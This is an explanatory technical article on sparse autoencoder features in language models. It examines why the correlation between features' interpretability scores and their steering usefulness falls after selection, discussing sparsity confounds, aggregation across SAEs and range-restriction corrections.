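# Why interpretability scores stop predicting usefulness among the best-selected model features

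## Features, interpretability scores and usefulness

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which encode what the model has computed about the text so far. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers represent. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated subjects. Since 2023, a popular remedy has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call each direction a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a mathematical symbol, first-person pronouns or gravitational lensing.

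Engineers want features for steering, which means amplifying a feature so that the model's output takes up its concept, and for monitoring, which means watching a feature to detect when a concept comes up. A feature can be easy to describe without being useful for either task. Whether the features that are easiest to describe are also the most useful depends a good deal on how one scores interpretability and usefulness, and on which features one looks at.

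### What a sparse autoencoder does

Take Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. At each token (a word or part of a word) its activity in a middle layer is a vector x of 2,304 numbers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on vectors like this. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present:

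h = ReLU(E x + b)

Here E is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature gets a positive activation only when x points far enough along that feature's row. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the activations:

x̂ = D h + c

The column of D that belongs to a feature is its output direction, and c is another list of offsets. Training adjusts all four quantities to make the following loss small:

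L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₆₃₈₄)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large λ, the SAE uses few features per token and reconstructs x less accurately. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard form. Later designs change the details. For instance, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 50 to 820 active features per token.

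Neither term of the loss measures how well a feature can be described or how it affects the text the model generates. Sparsity often produces nameable features as a by-product, but it can also make them less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them because other features have absorbed those cases. The loss rewards such gaps because leaving a feature inactive when another already implies it reduces total activation.

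A feature therefore has an encoder row, which detects something in the text, and an output direction, which changes the model's activity when added to it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the encoder as the detecting part and the decoder as the generating part. Training links the two, because the output direction has to help reconstruct the activity that the encoder row responded to. This is a reason to expect describable features to steer at least somewhat better than others, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because a direction can accurately represent part of the model's activity and still have little influence on the next word.

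### The interpretability score

A language model labels the features, since 16,384 are too many to label by hand. The interpretability score comes from SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, and measures how well a short description predicts which texts a feature activates on. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in detail.

For each feature they collect windows of text 21 tokens long. Twelve are centred on the feature's highest activations ("top" windows). Seven come from the remaining, weaker activations, with stronger ones more likely to be drawn ("importance-weighted" windows). Ten are random. The judge, a language model, first receives 15 of these, ten top and five importance-weighted, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of when the feature responds. Then comes the test. The judge receives its description and the 14 windows it has not seen (2 top, 2 importance-weighted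 and 10 random), shuffled and with no marks, and lists the ones it expects to activate the feature. A window counts as activating if any token in it exceeds 1% of the feature's highest recorded activation. The score is the judge's accuracy:

interpretability score = correct predictions / 14

One feature in Gemma-2-2B got the description "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions", and the judge then sorted all 14 windows correctly, for a score of 1.00.

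Ten of the 14 windows are random, and a selective feature usually doesn't activate on random text. A judge that always answered "none" would therefore get 10 of the 14 right and score 0.71 without understanding anything. For selective features, most of the useful information lies between 0.71 and 1. A feature that responds to a lot of ordinary text does not have this baseline, because it will activate on some of the random windows. Each window is worth 0.07, so a single mistake by the judge noticeably lowers the score.

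To score a whole SAE, Wang and colleagues average over 100 features drawn at random from 1,000 that they put through the procedure.

All of this concerns what a feature detects. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such descriptions are based entirely on activations over text samples and are initially independent of the feature's influence on the model's behaviour. Researchers often rely heavily on steering to check whether a description is right.

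### The steering score

To steer with a feature, one adds its output direction to the model's activity while the model writes:

x_steered = x + α m v

Here v is the output direction scaled to length one, m is a typical size for the feature (its highest activation, for example) and α is the strength. If α is too small, the text doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The workable range differs between features, so the strength has to be found separately for each.

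The scoring method comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of controlling a model. In their version, Wang and colleagues test each feature with ten ordinary instructions and six candidate strengths, and the model writes up to 128 tokens each time. They use five of the instructions to pick the strength with the best average score, and the other five to calculate the feature's final score at that strength. Without this split, a feature would get credit for whichever strength scored best on the test prompts by chance.

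A judge model rates every steered text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept is present (C), whether the text is relevant to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Suppose the feature is about cake and the instruction asks for a favourite food. An answer that praises mango in good English gets C = 0, I = 2 and F = 2. The ordinary average would be 1.33, even though steering had no effect. The harmonic mean approaches 0 as C shrinks, because the term 1/C grows without limit. With C = 0.1 the score is 3/(10 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 0.27, and with C = 0.01 it is about 0.03. The protocol therefore sets the score to 0 when any rating is 0. A text that repeats "cake" forty times also scores 0, because its fluency rating is 0. An answer that mentions cake awkwardly, with ratings of 1,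 2 and 2, scores 1.5.

The pi feature had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of 0.00. When Wang and colleagues amplified it and had the model continue "I heard that", the model wrote a sentence about people living with their own thoughts and did not mention pi.

In the concept rating, the judge compares the steered text with the feature's description from the interpretability procedure, so the steering and interpretability scores are not independent. A wrong description can lower a feature's steering score even when the feature changes the text consistently. A vague description can make a high rating easier to get. Another feature in the same study, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an interpretability score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32, and almost any English sentence contains a word for an action. The judge is also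 sometimes too strict. Jørgensen and Hansen found several cases in which it gave the concept a 0 even though the steered text was close to the label or matched it.

### Monitoring usefulness

A feature can be useful for monitoring even if it can't steer the model. Its monitoring usefulness is how well its activation detects a concept or behaviour that someone wants to watch for. A common measure is the probability that a random text containing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random text without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, cite a monitor built on SAE features that detected personal data in production at Rakuten, though they also say it is contested whether SAE features work better than the model's raw activity. Monitoring depends only on how well a feature detects its concept, which is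 also what the interpretability score tests, so a feature like the one for pi could be an excellent detector even if it is useless for steering.

### Two measures of correlation

Saying that two scores "go together" requires a number. Five invented features are enough to show the two measures in common use.

| Feature | Interpretability score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |
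| C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Pearson correlation, written r in a sample and ρ (rho) in a population, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For each feature, take the distance of each score from its average (0.8 for interpretability, 0.3 for steering) and multiply the two distances. The products add up to 0.06. Divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, each of which is 0.10 here:

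r = 0.06 / √(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.6

Kendall's tau (τ) uses only order. Five features make ten pairs. In seven of them the feature with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. The three exceptions are A with B, C with D and C with E. Tau is the difference as a share of all pairs:

τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4

Both measures run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association of the kind measured. They can differ sharply when a score is extreme. If feature C's steering score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, tau stays at 0.4 because the order has not changed, but Pearson's r drops to 0.17. Wang and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for tied scores. They apply it to 90 pairs of averages, one pair for each SAE, so their tau measures whether SAEs with more describable features steer better on average. The result can be different when comparing features within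 one SAE.

The textbook formulas for what selection does to a correlation use Pearson's version, so a conversion is necessary:

ρ = sin(π τ / 2)

The equation for converting tau to Pearson's r is exact when the two variables follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives the same equation solved for tau and calls it Greiner's relation, after a 1909 paper. For the five features in the table, the equation converts a tau of 0.4 to an r of 0.59, close to the 0.6 calculated directly. With the extreme value for feature C, it would still give 0.59, but the r calculated directly would be 0.17. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes neither measure. Stretching the scale unevenly, so that gaps at the top grow more than those at the bottom, changes Pearson's r but not tau,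 which is one of the measures that *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) describes as unchanged by any strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

Across the 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. This tau converts to a correlation (rho) of about 0.45, which would mean that one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The conversion assumes normally distributed scores, and bounded scores like these cannot be exactly normal, so 0.45 is an approximation.

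### Why researchers select features, and what might follow

Most features are poor tools for steering. Before any selection, the average steering score in the three models that Wang and colleagues tested was between 0.13 and 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2. Wu and colleagues had already found that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, especially prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results by selecting features. They matched features to the tags on forum posts, dropped those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the top 50 pairs of feature and tag for each forum. This came close to the performance of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Anyone steering a model in practice would likewise choose good features over average ones.

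Selecting features before testing them also saves time and money. Wang and colleagues spent about 15 hours and $5 in judge fees on a steering evaluation of 100 features in their smallest model. At that rate, evaluating all 16,384 features of one SAE would take more than three months. A faster selector, such as a feature's effect on the model's next-token distribution, needs only a couple of passes through the model per feature and can narrow the field before the steering test. Monitoring also involves selection. Mallagundla and Patel kept 150 features per layer out of 16,384.

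When Wang and colleagues kept only the features with the largest effects on the next-token distribution, the correlation between interpretability scores and usefulness for steering fell to nearly zero, and in some groups of SAEs it became negative. This result has two possible explanations.

The drop in correlation may be an artifact of how the researchers selected or scored the features, with no change in the underlying relation between describability and steering. Keeping only the strongest features leaves less variation to correlate, selecting by a third quantity can create or cancel a correlation, and noise in the scores can hide one. If so, an SAE's interpretability score would still be a modest guide to how well its features steer in general.

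The divergence may instead be real, meaning that interpretability scores and usefulness are weakly or negatively related across all features, or specifically among the effective ones, no matter how one samples them. Training SAEs to have more describable features would then do little for steering, and might harm it.

Which explanation is right hardly matters to an engineer choosing among features that have already been filtered, because the interpretability score is a poor guide within that set either way. But it matters a great deal for deciding what to train SAEs for, and for judging whether a good description of a feature is any evidence that the feature can be used to control the model. Both explanations could be true, with selection exaggerating a real divergence, so the remaining question is how much of the fall from 0.298 each can account for.

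## The study of 90 sparse autoencoders in which the correlation vanished

The fall from 0.298 comes from comparing whole SAEs, not individual features, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Within each model, every SAE was trained on the same middle layer, with about 16,000 features and roughly 500 million tokens of openly licensed text.

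The five designs differ in how they determine which features are active. ReLU is the standard form, with a penalty on activation. TopK keeps a fixed number of features per token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold and sets activations below it to zero. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token, so a low L0 means a sparse SAE. The six L0 targets were 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. In ReLU and Gated SAEs, L0 depends on the penalty and only approximates the target.

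Each SAE received an interpretability score and a steering score, both averaged over the same 100 random features. Across the 4,005 possible pairs of the 90 SAEs, the two scores had a tau of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). When Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the steering scores among the SAEs, they almost never got a tau that far from zero (p = 0.0002). Interpretability and steering therefore had a real but modest association across these SAEs before any selection.

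### How the selector works

Wang and colleagues suspected that the association was weak because most features hardly steer at all. To find the ones that do, they introduced a selector called Delta Token Confidence. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. The model reads the phrase "From my experience," twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified, and each time it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write p₁ for the highest of these probabilities. Then

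C = −log p₁

ΔC = C (feature amplified) − C (normal)

Despite the name, a high C means low confidence. Suppose the most likely next token normally has a probability of 0.20. If amplifying the feature raises the highest probability to 0.60, ΔC is −1.10. If amplifying it lowers the highest probability to 0.05, ΔC is +1.39. A feature with a ΔC near zero leaves the model about as certain as before. The general formula averages over the k most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues tried k = 1, 3, 5 and 10 on two of the models and kept k = 1, which gave the best steering scores on both.

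The selector does not use the feature's description. A feature that makes the model almost certain that the next token is a comma would rank near the top, even if its description is about gravitational lensing. A feature that replaces the most likely token with another at the same probability has a ΔC of zero, even though the text would change. An older selector, the output score, instead measures whether amplifying a feature promotes a set of tokens that represent it.

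The choice of phrase may matter too. The paper's appendix describes the amplification as multiplying the feature's activation by ten. Taken literally, this does nothing to a feature that has zero activation after "From my experience,". The description doesn't make clear how the procedure treats such features.

For each SAE, Wang and colleagues ranked the 100 features by ΔC and built sets from both ends of the ranking. At each end they took the one, two, three, four or five most extreme features, or a percentage such as the most extreme 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. This gives as many as 14 different sets of one to 20 features. They averaged the steering scores in each set and kept the set with the highest average. An SAE's score after selection is therefore the highest of several averages, and is partly due to luck.

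The selected features steered much better:

| Model | All 100 features | Output score | Delta Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The average more than doubled in every model, though 0.4 is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Relevance to the instruction changed little, so the selected features were not simply making the model ignore its instructions.

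The 52.52% improvement over the output score given in the abstract is a difference in percentage points, averaged over three models. In Gemma-2-2B, selecting features by Delta Token Confidence raised the steering score by 146% over the unselected features, and selecting them by the output score raised it by 75%, a difference of 71 percentage points. Measured directly against the output score, the improvement is 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models, or about 30% on average.

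Selecting features raised the scores of some SAE designs far more than others. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for BatchTopK rose from 0.133 to 0.516, while JumpReLU started at almost the same level and reached only 0.238. In Gemma-2-9B, the average for Gated SAEs rose only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.143. The averages of the five designs in Gemma-2-2B were between 0.117 and 0.142 before selection, but spread out to between 0.238 and 0.516 afterwards. An SAE's rank before selection was a poor guide to its rank afterwards.

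### Two versions of the result

Wang and colleagues have published two different answers to what happened to the correlation. In the October 2025 preprint, they correlated each SAE's interpretability score with its percentage gain from selection:

gain = 100 × (score after selection − score before) / score before

Tau was −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067. The conference version, published at ICLR 2026, used the steering score after selection instead of the gain, and tau was 0.082, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224.

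The preprint's figure measures whether SAEs with more describable features gain more from selection in percentage terms, and a percentage gain is largest where the starting score is low. The conference version uses the same kind of steering score before and after selection, so only its 0.082 is directly comparable with the original 0.298. In pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score was better for steering about 65% of the time before selection and about 54% of the time after.

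The sign of the overall result changed between the November 2025 NeurIPS workshop version and the ICLR version, but Wang and colleagues wrote in both abstracts that the correlation "vanishes" and "can even become negative".

"Vanishes" is a little strong for a coefficient of 0.082. The interval includes zero but also 0.22, which converts to a Pearson correlation of about 0.34, so a modest positive relation could have remained after the selection.

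The evidence that the correlation fell at all is stronger. Wang and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two taus. If the taus are treated as independent estimates, the drop of 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.10, so chance alone would not often produce it. Tau also fell by about 0.27 in each model, from 0.22 to −0.05 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.46 to 0.19 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.31 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

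The evidence for a negative correlation is much weaker. Besides the overall figure, the conference version gives tau for 14 groups of SAEs, five grouped by design, six by sparsity target and three by model. Tau is negative in four of the 14 groups after selection.

| Group | Tau after selection | p |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| L0 of about 520 | −0.18 | 0.37 |
| ReLU | −0.10 | 0.58 |
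| Gemma-2-2B | −0.05 | 0.70 |

None of these is close to significant. Three of the 14 groups were already negative before selection, including the Gated SAEs at −0.20.

After selection, the only significant correlation is a positive one among TopK SAEs, where tau was 0.47 (p = 0.008), up from 0.39 before selection. This result also needs some caution. If there were 14 independent groups with no true correlation in any of them, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 10%. TopK and BatchTopK are also closely related designs, so it would be odd if describable features were associated with good steering in one and bad steering in the other. With only 18 SAEs in each group, noise is the simpler explanation for the contrast.

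In the preprint, tau between interpretability and percentage gain was negative in all three models, but not significant in any of them. The average was −0.11, with a reported interval from −0.145 to −0.048. This interval excludes zero, but it is weaker evidence for a negative relation than it seems. Its ends are exactly the lowest and highest of the three taus, and an interval built by resampling three numbers cannot extend beyond them, however uncertain each one is.

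### SAEs are the unit of comparison

It would be natural to assume that the researchers took the most effective features, looked up how describable each one was and found no relation to steering. That is not how they calculated the tau of 0.082. The two comparisons were:

before selection: average interpretability of 100 random features, against average steering of the same 100

after selection: average interpretability of the same 100 random features, against average steering of the best set

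The analysis kept all 90 SAEs and their original interpretability scores, and changed only the steering scores. The selected features are a small part of the 100, so their interpretability barely affects the SAE's average. If the best set has five features and their interpretability scores rise from 0.6 to 1.0, the average rises by only 0.02.

The second tau measures whether SAEs whose features are generally describable also contain a few features that steer well. This matters to someone choosing an SAE from a catalogue by its interpretability score, but it doesn't show whether the features that steer well are themselves describable. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call interpretability "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental" in the features that steer best. They examine individual features in separate tests, but this pair of taus doesn't support a claim about individual features.

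An invented example with three SAEs of three features each illustrates the difference. Each entry gives a feature's interpretability score, followed by its steering score.

| SAE | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Q | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.3 |
| R | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.4 |

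Going by the averages, the SAE with the more describable features always steers better, and tau is 1. Inside each SAE the order is exactly reversed, and tau is −1. If one ignores which SAE the features belong to and correlates all nine, Pearson's r is 0. Covariance, which is the average product of the two distances from the mean, splits neatly into the two levels:

overall covariance = covariance of the SAE averages + average covariance within SAEs

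Here the two terms are +0.0067 and −0.0067, so they cancel. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how two variables are related among individuals from how their group averages are related.

If we select the best steering feature from each SAE, as Wang and colleagues did with their sets, we always get feature 1, the least describable of the three. Yet the correlation between the SAEs' average interpretability and the selected steering scores (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) is perfect. The reverse is also possible: the best steering features could be the most describable ones in every SAE while the correlation across SAEs is zero. The drop from 0.298 to 0.082 is compatible with either case.

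The "most effective features" here are also only the best of 100 drawn at random from the roughly 16,000 in each SAE. That sample will usually not include the SAE's strongest steering features.

### Sparsity as a common cause

Two scores can correlate across SAEs because a third property, most obviously sparsity, affects both. Wang and colleagues found that sparser SAEs, those with lower L0, were more interpretable. Part of this difference follows from how the judge's test works. With an L0 of 50, the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens. If activations fell at random, it would be active in about 6% of the 21-token windows, so on average fewer than one of the test's ten random windows would activate it. With an L0 of 820, the average feature is active on 5% of tokens and in about 66% of windows. A judge that always answered "none" would then score about 0.67 on the sparse SAE and 0.24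 on the dense one. Real activations cluster in particular texts, which narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

If sparse SAEs are both easier to describe and better for steering, the two scores will correlate across a mix of sparse and dense SAEs, even if describability contributes nothing to steering. Comparing only SAEs with the same sparsity target removes most of this effect.

| Target L0 | Tau before selection | Tau after selection |
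|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Before selection, the average tau among SAEs matched by sparsity is 0.17, a little over half of the overall 0.298, and its interval (−0.03 to 0.36) includes zero. Matching by design or by model changes tau much less, giving averages of 0.26 and 0.33. So of the three choices made in building the 90 SAEs, sparsity is the most plausible common cause.

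Wang and colleagues set out to vary one choice at a time, but the 15 SAEs at each sparsity target include all five designs and all three models. Their overall "axis-controlled" figure of 0.25 averages the results for design, sparsity and model. Only the groups matched on sparsity hold it fixed, so their figure of 0.17 is better for removing the influence of sparsity.

Tau falls from 0.54 in the sparsest group to −0.22 at an L0 of about 520. A common cause does not explain this fall, because sparsity is nearly constant within each group. The relation between describability and steering seems to depend on how sparse the SAE is, so interpretability scores may be informative about steering only in sparse SAEs. But each group has only 15 SAEs. The interval at an L0 of 520 runs from −0.59 to 0.16, and of the six groups, only the one at 50 has a tau clearly different from zero.

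Most of the drop in tau after selection comes from comparisons between sparser and denser SAEs. Of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, 630 have the same sparsity target and 3,375 have different ones. Tau is a count over pairs, so one can calculate it for each kind from the published numbers. It fell from 0.17 to 0.10 among pairs with the same target, and from 0.32 to about 0.08 among pairs with different targets. Plausibly, a dense SAE has a worse average feature but still contains a few good ones, so picking the best features from each SAE removes the advantage of sparsity. The correlation would then fall because sparsity no longer affected both scores, without any change in how describability relates to steering. The uncertainty in the groups with matched targets is too large to establish this, and extra noise in the scores after selection would also lower tau for both kinds of pair.

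Reconstruction quality fits the same pattern. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the model's predictive accuracy survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activity. SAEs that did better on this had lower interpretability scores (tau −0.43) and lower steering scores (−0.24). Dense SAEs reconstruct better because they have more features to work with, so reconstruction quality partly stands in for L0. One can estimate how much of the original association it accounts for with a partial correlation, the correlation left between two variables when a third is held fixed. Writing M for interpretability, S for steering and R for reconstruction:

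partial r = (r_MS − r_MR × r_SR) / √((1 − r_MR²)(1 − r_SR²))

Converted to Pearson correlations with the sine formula, the three taus become 0.45, −0.63 and −0.37. The product of the last two is 0.23, which is the correlation one would expect between interpretability and steering if reconstruction were their only link. The partial correlation is

(0.45 − 0.23) / √(0.60 × 0.86) = 0.30

or a tau of about 0.19. That is close to the 0.17 from matching on sparsity. Both estimates leave a weaker positive relation that neither sparsity nor reconstruction explains, although the conversion is only approximate for scores like these.

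L0 may also change what the features are, not just how many are active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data made from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, the SAE blended concepts that tend to occur together into the same feature, because doing so reduced its reconstruction error to 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features under the same limit. Setting L0 too high also produced blended features, though many features were still correct.

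In Gemma-2-2B, at the same layer that Wang and colleagues used, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best L0 at around 200. They suspect that a lower L0 is one reason SAEs have often steered poorly, because adding a blended direction pushes the model towards combinations of concepts that never occur in real text. If so, SAEs with an L0 of 50 should steer worse than those with 160. The negative correlation between reconstruction and steering suggests the opposite, that sparser SAEs steer better. Both could be true if steering peaks at a moderate L0 and then declines over the long range up to 820, because tau captures only the overall trend. Wang and colleagues do not report how steering scores vary with L0, so their results don't show whether this happens in their SAEs.

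Later work has found little effect of sparsity on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen compared sparse and dense versions of Google's publicly released SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and found that the choice made little difference. They present this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues, but they had already selected their features by matching them to labels, so their result fits the idea that sparsity matters for the average feature and much less for the selected ones. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 SAEs at one layer for steering a model away from harmful requests, and neither L0 nor reconstruction quality was consistently related to how well the steering worked. Neither study retested the correlation between interpretability and steering scores, and there seems to be no published replication of it, either before or after feature selection.

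### The training objective as an explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between interpretability and steering to the training loss, which rewards reconstruction and sparsity but not steering. They argue that this produces features people can describe, but not necessarily features that steer well. They cite the reconstruction measures, which are more strongly associated with interpretability (about 0.4, ignoring the sign) than with steering (about 0.2). They conclude that the gap is a structural consequence of training and "not an artifact of our evaluation".

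The first part of this argument is sound. There is little reason to expect a loss that does not measure steering to produce features that steer well, and the low scores before selection are consistent with that. The correlations are weaker support. Both are negative, so the SAEs that did best at reconstruction tended to have the least describable features. If training for reconstruction made features describable, the opposite should happen. The pattern looks more like the effect of sparsity, which raises interpretability scores and reduces reconstruction accuracy. The difference between 0.4 and 0.2 could also arise because steering scores are noisier than interpretability scores, which would weaken every correlation that involves steering.

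A training objective that ignores steering could explain why the correlation was only 0.298, but it doesn't predict a further drop when the researchers replace the average feature with the best few, since the selected features came from the same training as the rest. All 90 SAEs were trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so comparing them with one another cannot isolate the effect of that objective. Isolating it would require SAEs trained partly for steering.

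## Range restriction: how keeping only the best cases shrinks a correlation

Range restriction is the fall in a correlation that can occur when researchers keep only cases with similar values of a variable, even though the cases themselves haven't changed. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, gives the example of age and athletic performance. Toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy twenty-year-olds, but a study of college students alone would find little effect of age, because the students are all about the same age and differ in speed mostly for other reasons.

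Selection can shrink correlations between feature scores in the same way. Suppose a researcher scores thousands of features, finds a correlation of 0.45 between interpretability and steering, and then keeps the 10% that steer best. Their steering scores are all fairly similar, so they vary less with interpretability, and other influences account for a larger share of the remaining differences.

### How much the correlation shrinks

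Put both scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and write M for interpretability and S for steering. If they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

M = ρS + e

where e is the part of interpretability that has nothing to do with steering. Its variance is 1 − ρ². Keeping only the features with high S removes a share k of the variance of S and leaves e alone. Among the features that remain:

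variance of S = 1 − k

covariance of M and S = ρ(1 − k)

variance of M = ρ²(1 − k) + (1 − ρ²) = 1 − kρ²

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the correlation after selection is

r′ = ρ√(1 − k) / √(1 − kρ²)

The value of k comes from the normal curve. If t is the cutoff and λ is the average of the cases above it, k = λ(λ − t). For the top 10%, t is 1.282 and λ is 1.755, so k is 0.83. Keeping a tenth of the features removes 83% of the variance in steering, and the correlation becomes

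r′ = 0.45 × 0.41 / 0.91 = 0.20

| Share of features kept | Variance of S removed (k) | Correlation after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Most of the drop in correlation happens early in the selection. Dropping the worse half of the features lowers the correlation to 0.29, while going from the top 10% to the top 1% lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.15.

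Range restriction can't reduce the correlation to zero or change its sign, because everything that multiplies ρ in the formula is positive. A negative correlation after selection must have another cause, such as chance, a relation that turns downwards among the strongest features, or selection on a third variable. If the true correlation among the kept features is 0.20, a sample of 20 of them will still show a negative correlation by chance roughly one time in five. An 80% chance of distinguishing 0.20 from zero requires about 190 kept features.

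In this example, interpretability still helps predict which features are kept. A feature one standard deviation above average in interpretability has an 18% chance of being among the top 10% for steering, while a feature one standard deviation below has a 3% chance. Someone looking only at the kept features would see a correlation of 0.20 and might conclude that the score was of little use. The psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, described the same mistake with entrance examinations. He called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination as a means of selection by how well it predicts the order of merit among those who passed.

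### Why the slope sometimes survives

A regression slope measures how much one variable changes, on average, for each one-unit increase in the other. Unlike a correlation, it can stay the same after selection, depending on which variable the researcher selects on.

On a scatter plot with interpretability along the bottom and steering up the side, selecting on interpretability, the predictor, keeps some vertical slices and removes the rest. Each remaining slice is complete, so its average steering score is unchanged and the line through the averages has the same slope. If only the top 10% remain, the correlation falls to 0.20, but each standard deviation of interpretability still goes with 0.45 standard deviations of steering, both measured before selection.

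Selecting on steering, the outcome, cuts the bottom off every slice. It cuts most from the slices with low interpretability, where only features that steer unusually well for their interpretability get through. Before selection, features one standard deviation above and below average in interpretability differ by 0.90 standard deviations in average steering. Among the top 10% for steering, the difference is only 0.14. The slope of the best-fitting line falls from 0.45 to

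ρ(1 − k) / (1 − kρ²) = 0.45 × 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.09

Reversing the regression, so that steering predicts interpretability, fixes this. Selection on steering is then selection on the predictor, and the slope is ρ(1 − k) / (1 − k), which equals ρ. A researcher who has kept the best steering features can therefore compare their slope with the slope in the full set. If the slopes are the same, range restriction is enough to explain the lower correlation. If the slope is much flatter among the kept features, either the relation is weaker there or one of the two scores no longer distinguishes between them.

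### Correcting for the selection

The formula for r′ can also run backwards. The psychologist Robert Thorndike set out three corrections of this kind in 1949. By far the most widely used, according to Le and Schmidt (2006), is the one for direct restriction, in which researchers select cases solely on one of the two variables being correlated:

r_c = r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the kept cases and u is the standard deviation of the selected variable before selection divided by its standard deviation afterwards. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives an equivalent formula, under the name Thorndike Case 2. In the running example, u = 1/√(1 − 0.83), or about 2.43, and r is 0.203 before rounding:

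r_c = 0.203 × 2.43 / √(1 + 0.041 × 4.91) = 0.45

The only thing this correction needs from the unselected features is the standard deviation of their steering scores.

Brown, Oswald and Converse, in *Correlation Adjustment Equations*, point out that a corrected correlation is less biased but has a larger standard error. If the 0.20 came from 100 kept features, its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.38. Applying the formula to both ends gives 0.02 to 0.71, so the corrected estimate of 0.45 would be compatible with anything from almost no relation to a strong one.

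Researchers often select on something other than the two scores they are correlating. Universities admit students on interviews as well as tests, and Wang and colleagues chose features by Delta Token Confidence, the change in the model's certainty about the next token. This is indirect restriction. If researchers have recorded the selector, Z, they can use another of Thorndike's corrections:

r_c = [r_MS + r_MZ r_SZ (u² − 1)] / √([1 + r_MZ²(u² − 1)] [1 + r_SZ²(u² − 1)])

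The three correlations on the right come from the kept cases, and u is now the ratio of standard deviations for the selector.

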